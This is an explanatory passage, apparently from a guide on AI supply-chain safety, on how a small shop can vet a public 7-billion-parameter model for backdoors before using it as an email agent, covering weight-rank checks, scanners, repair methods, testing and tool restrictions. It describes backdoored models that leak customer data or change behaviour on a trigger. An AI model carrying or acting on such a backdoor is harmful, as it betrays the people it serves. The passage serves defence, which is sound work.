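Suppose a small online shop wants an agent to answer customer emails and has found a suitable 7-billion-parameter model in a public repository. The model can look up orders and send replies. The shop has 1,000 clean examples of good answers but none of the model's training data.

The shop should first check whether it needs this particular model. If the uploader fine-tuned a well-known base model, the shop can get that base from its original maker and train a low-rank adapter on its own examples. This avoids anything the uploader added, though not a backdoor in the base. If the result answers emails nearly as well, the shop has little reason to take the extra risk of using the uploader's version.

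If the shop still prefers the uploaded model, it should scan the file for malicious code, open it on an isolated computer and record its hash. These checks show that the file is reasonably safe to load and let the shop confirm that later copies are identical, but they don't show whether the weights themselves are safe.

Comparing the model's weights with those of its base model also takes little compute. If the uploader claims to have trained only a rank-eight adapter, the difference in each weight matrix should have a rank of at most eight, apart from rounding errors. A higher rank would show that the description is wrong, which is a good reason to reject the model. A rank within the limit is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because a backdoor can fit inside an adapter.

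Next, the shop can run a scanner like Microsoft's. If it finds a string that reliably makes the agent misbehave, the shop should discard the model. If it finds nothing, and the shop had put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, that chance falls to about 0.12%, assuming the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. But this applies only to backdoors like the ones in Microsoft's first task. The chance of a backdoor that the scanner can't detect doesn't change. The shop could also use Haselhorst and colleagues' method, since the 10,000 prompts it needs are publicly available and don't have to be labelled.

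The shop could then repair the model as a precaution, using 300 of its examples and keeping 700 for testing. Li and Kim's method seems the most suitable, because it needs only about 200 clean examples for the final fine-tuning and no knowledge of the attacker's aim. It worked well in their tests on models of this size, but those backdoors changed the model's tone or made it refuse requests. Nobody knows whether it works as well on an agent that leaks data. Planting and removing a known trigger has worked on agents, but mostly in experiments that made the planted and original backdoors unusually alike.

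The 700 test examples can reveal serious damage to the model. If it answers 90% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the shop might not notice a smaller drop in accuracy. Running the same repair on the clean base would show how much damage the repair does by itself. Neither test measures the attack success rate, because the shop doesn't have the trigger.

The most dependable step is to restrict the agent's tools. The shop can write ordinary software that lets the agent look up only the orders of the customer who wrote the email, and reply only to that customer's address. A backdoor like Kaplan's could not then send the customer list to an outsider. The agent could still insult someone or promise a refund, so a person should approve refunds and read a sample of the replies.

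The shop should also keep a log of what the agent reads and does. If a backdoor activates, the log may contain the trigger. Repairs work much better when the defender has the trigger, as Min and colleagues found with image classifiers.
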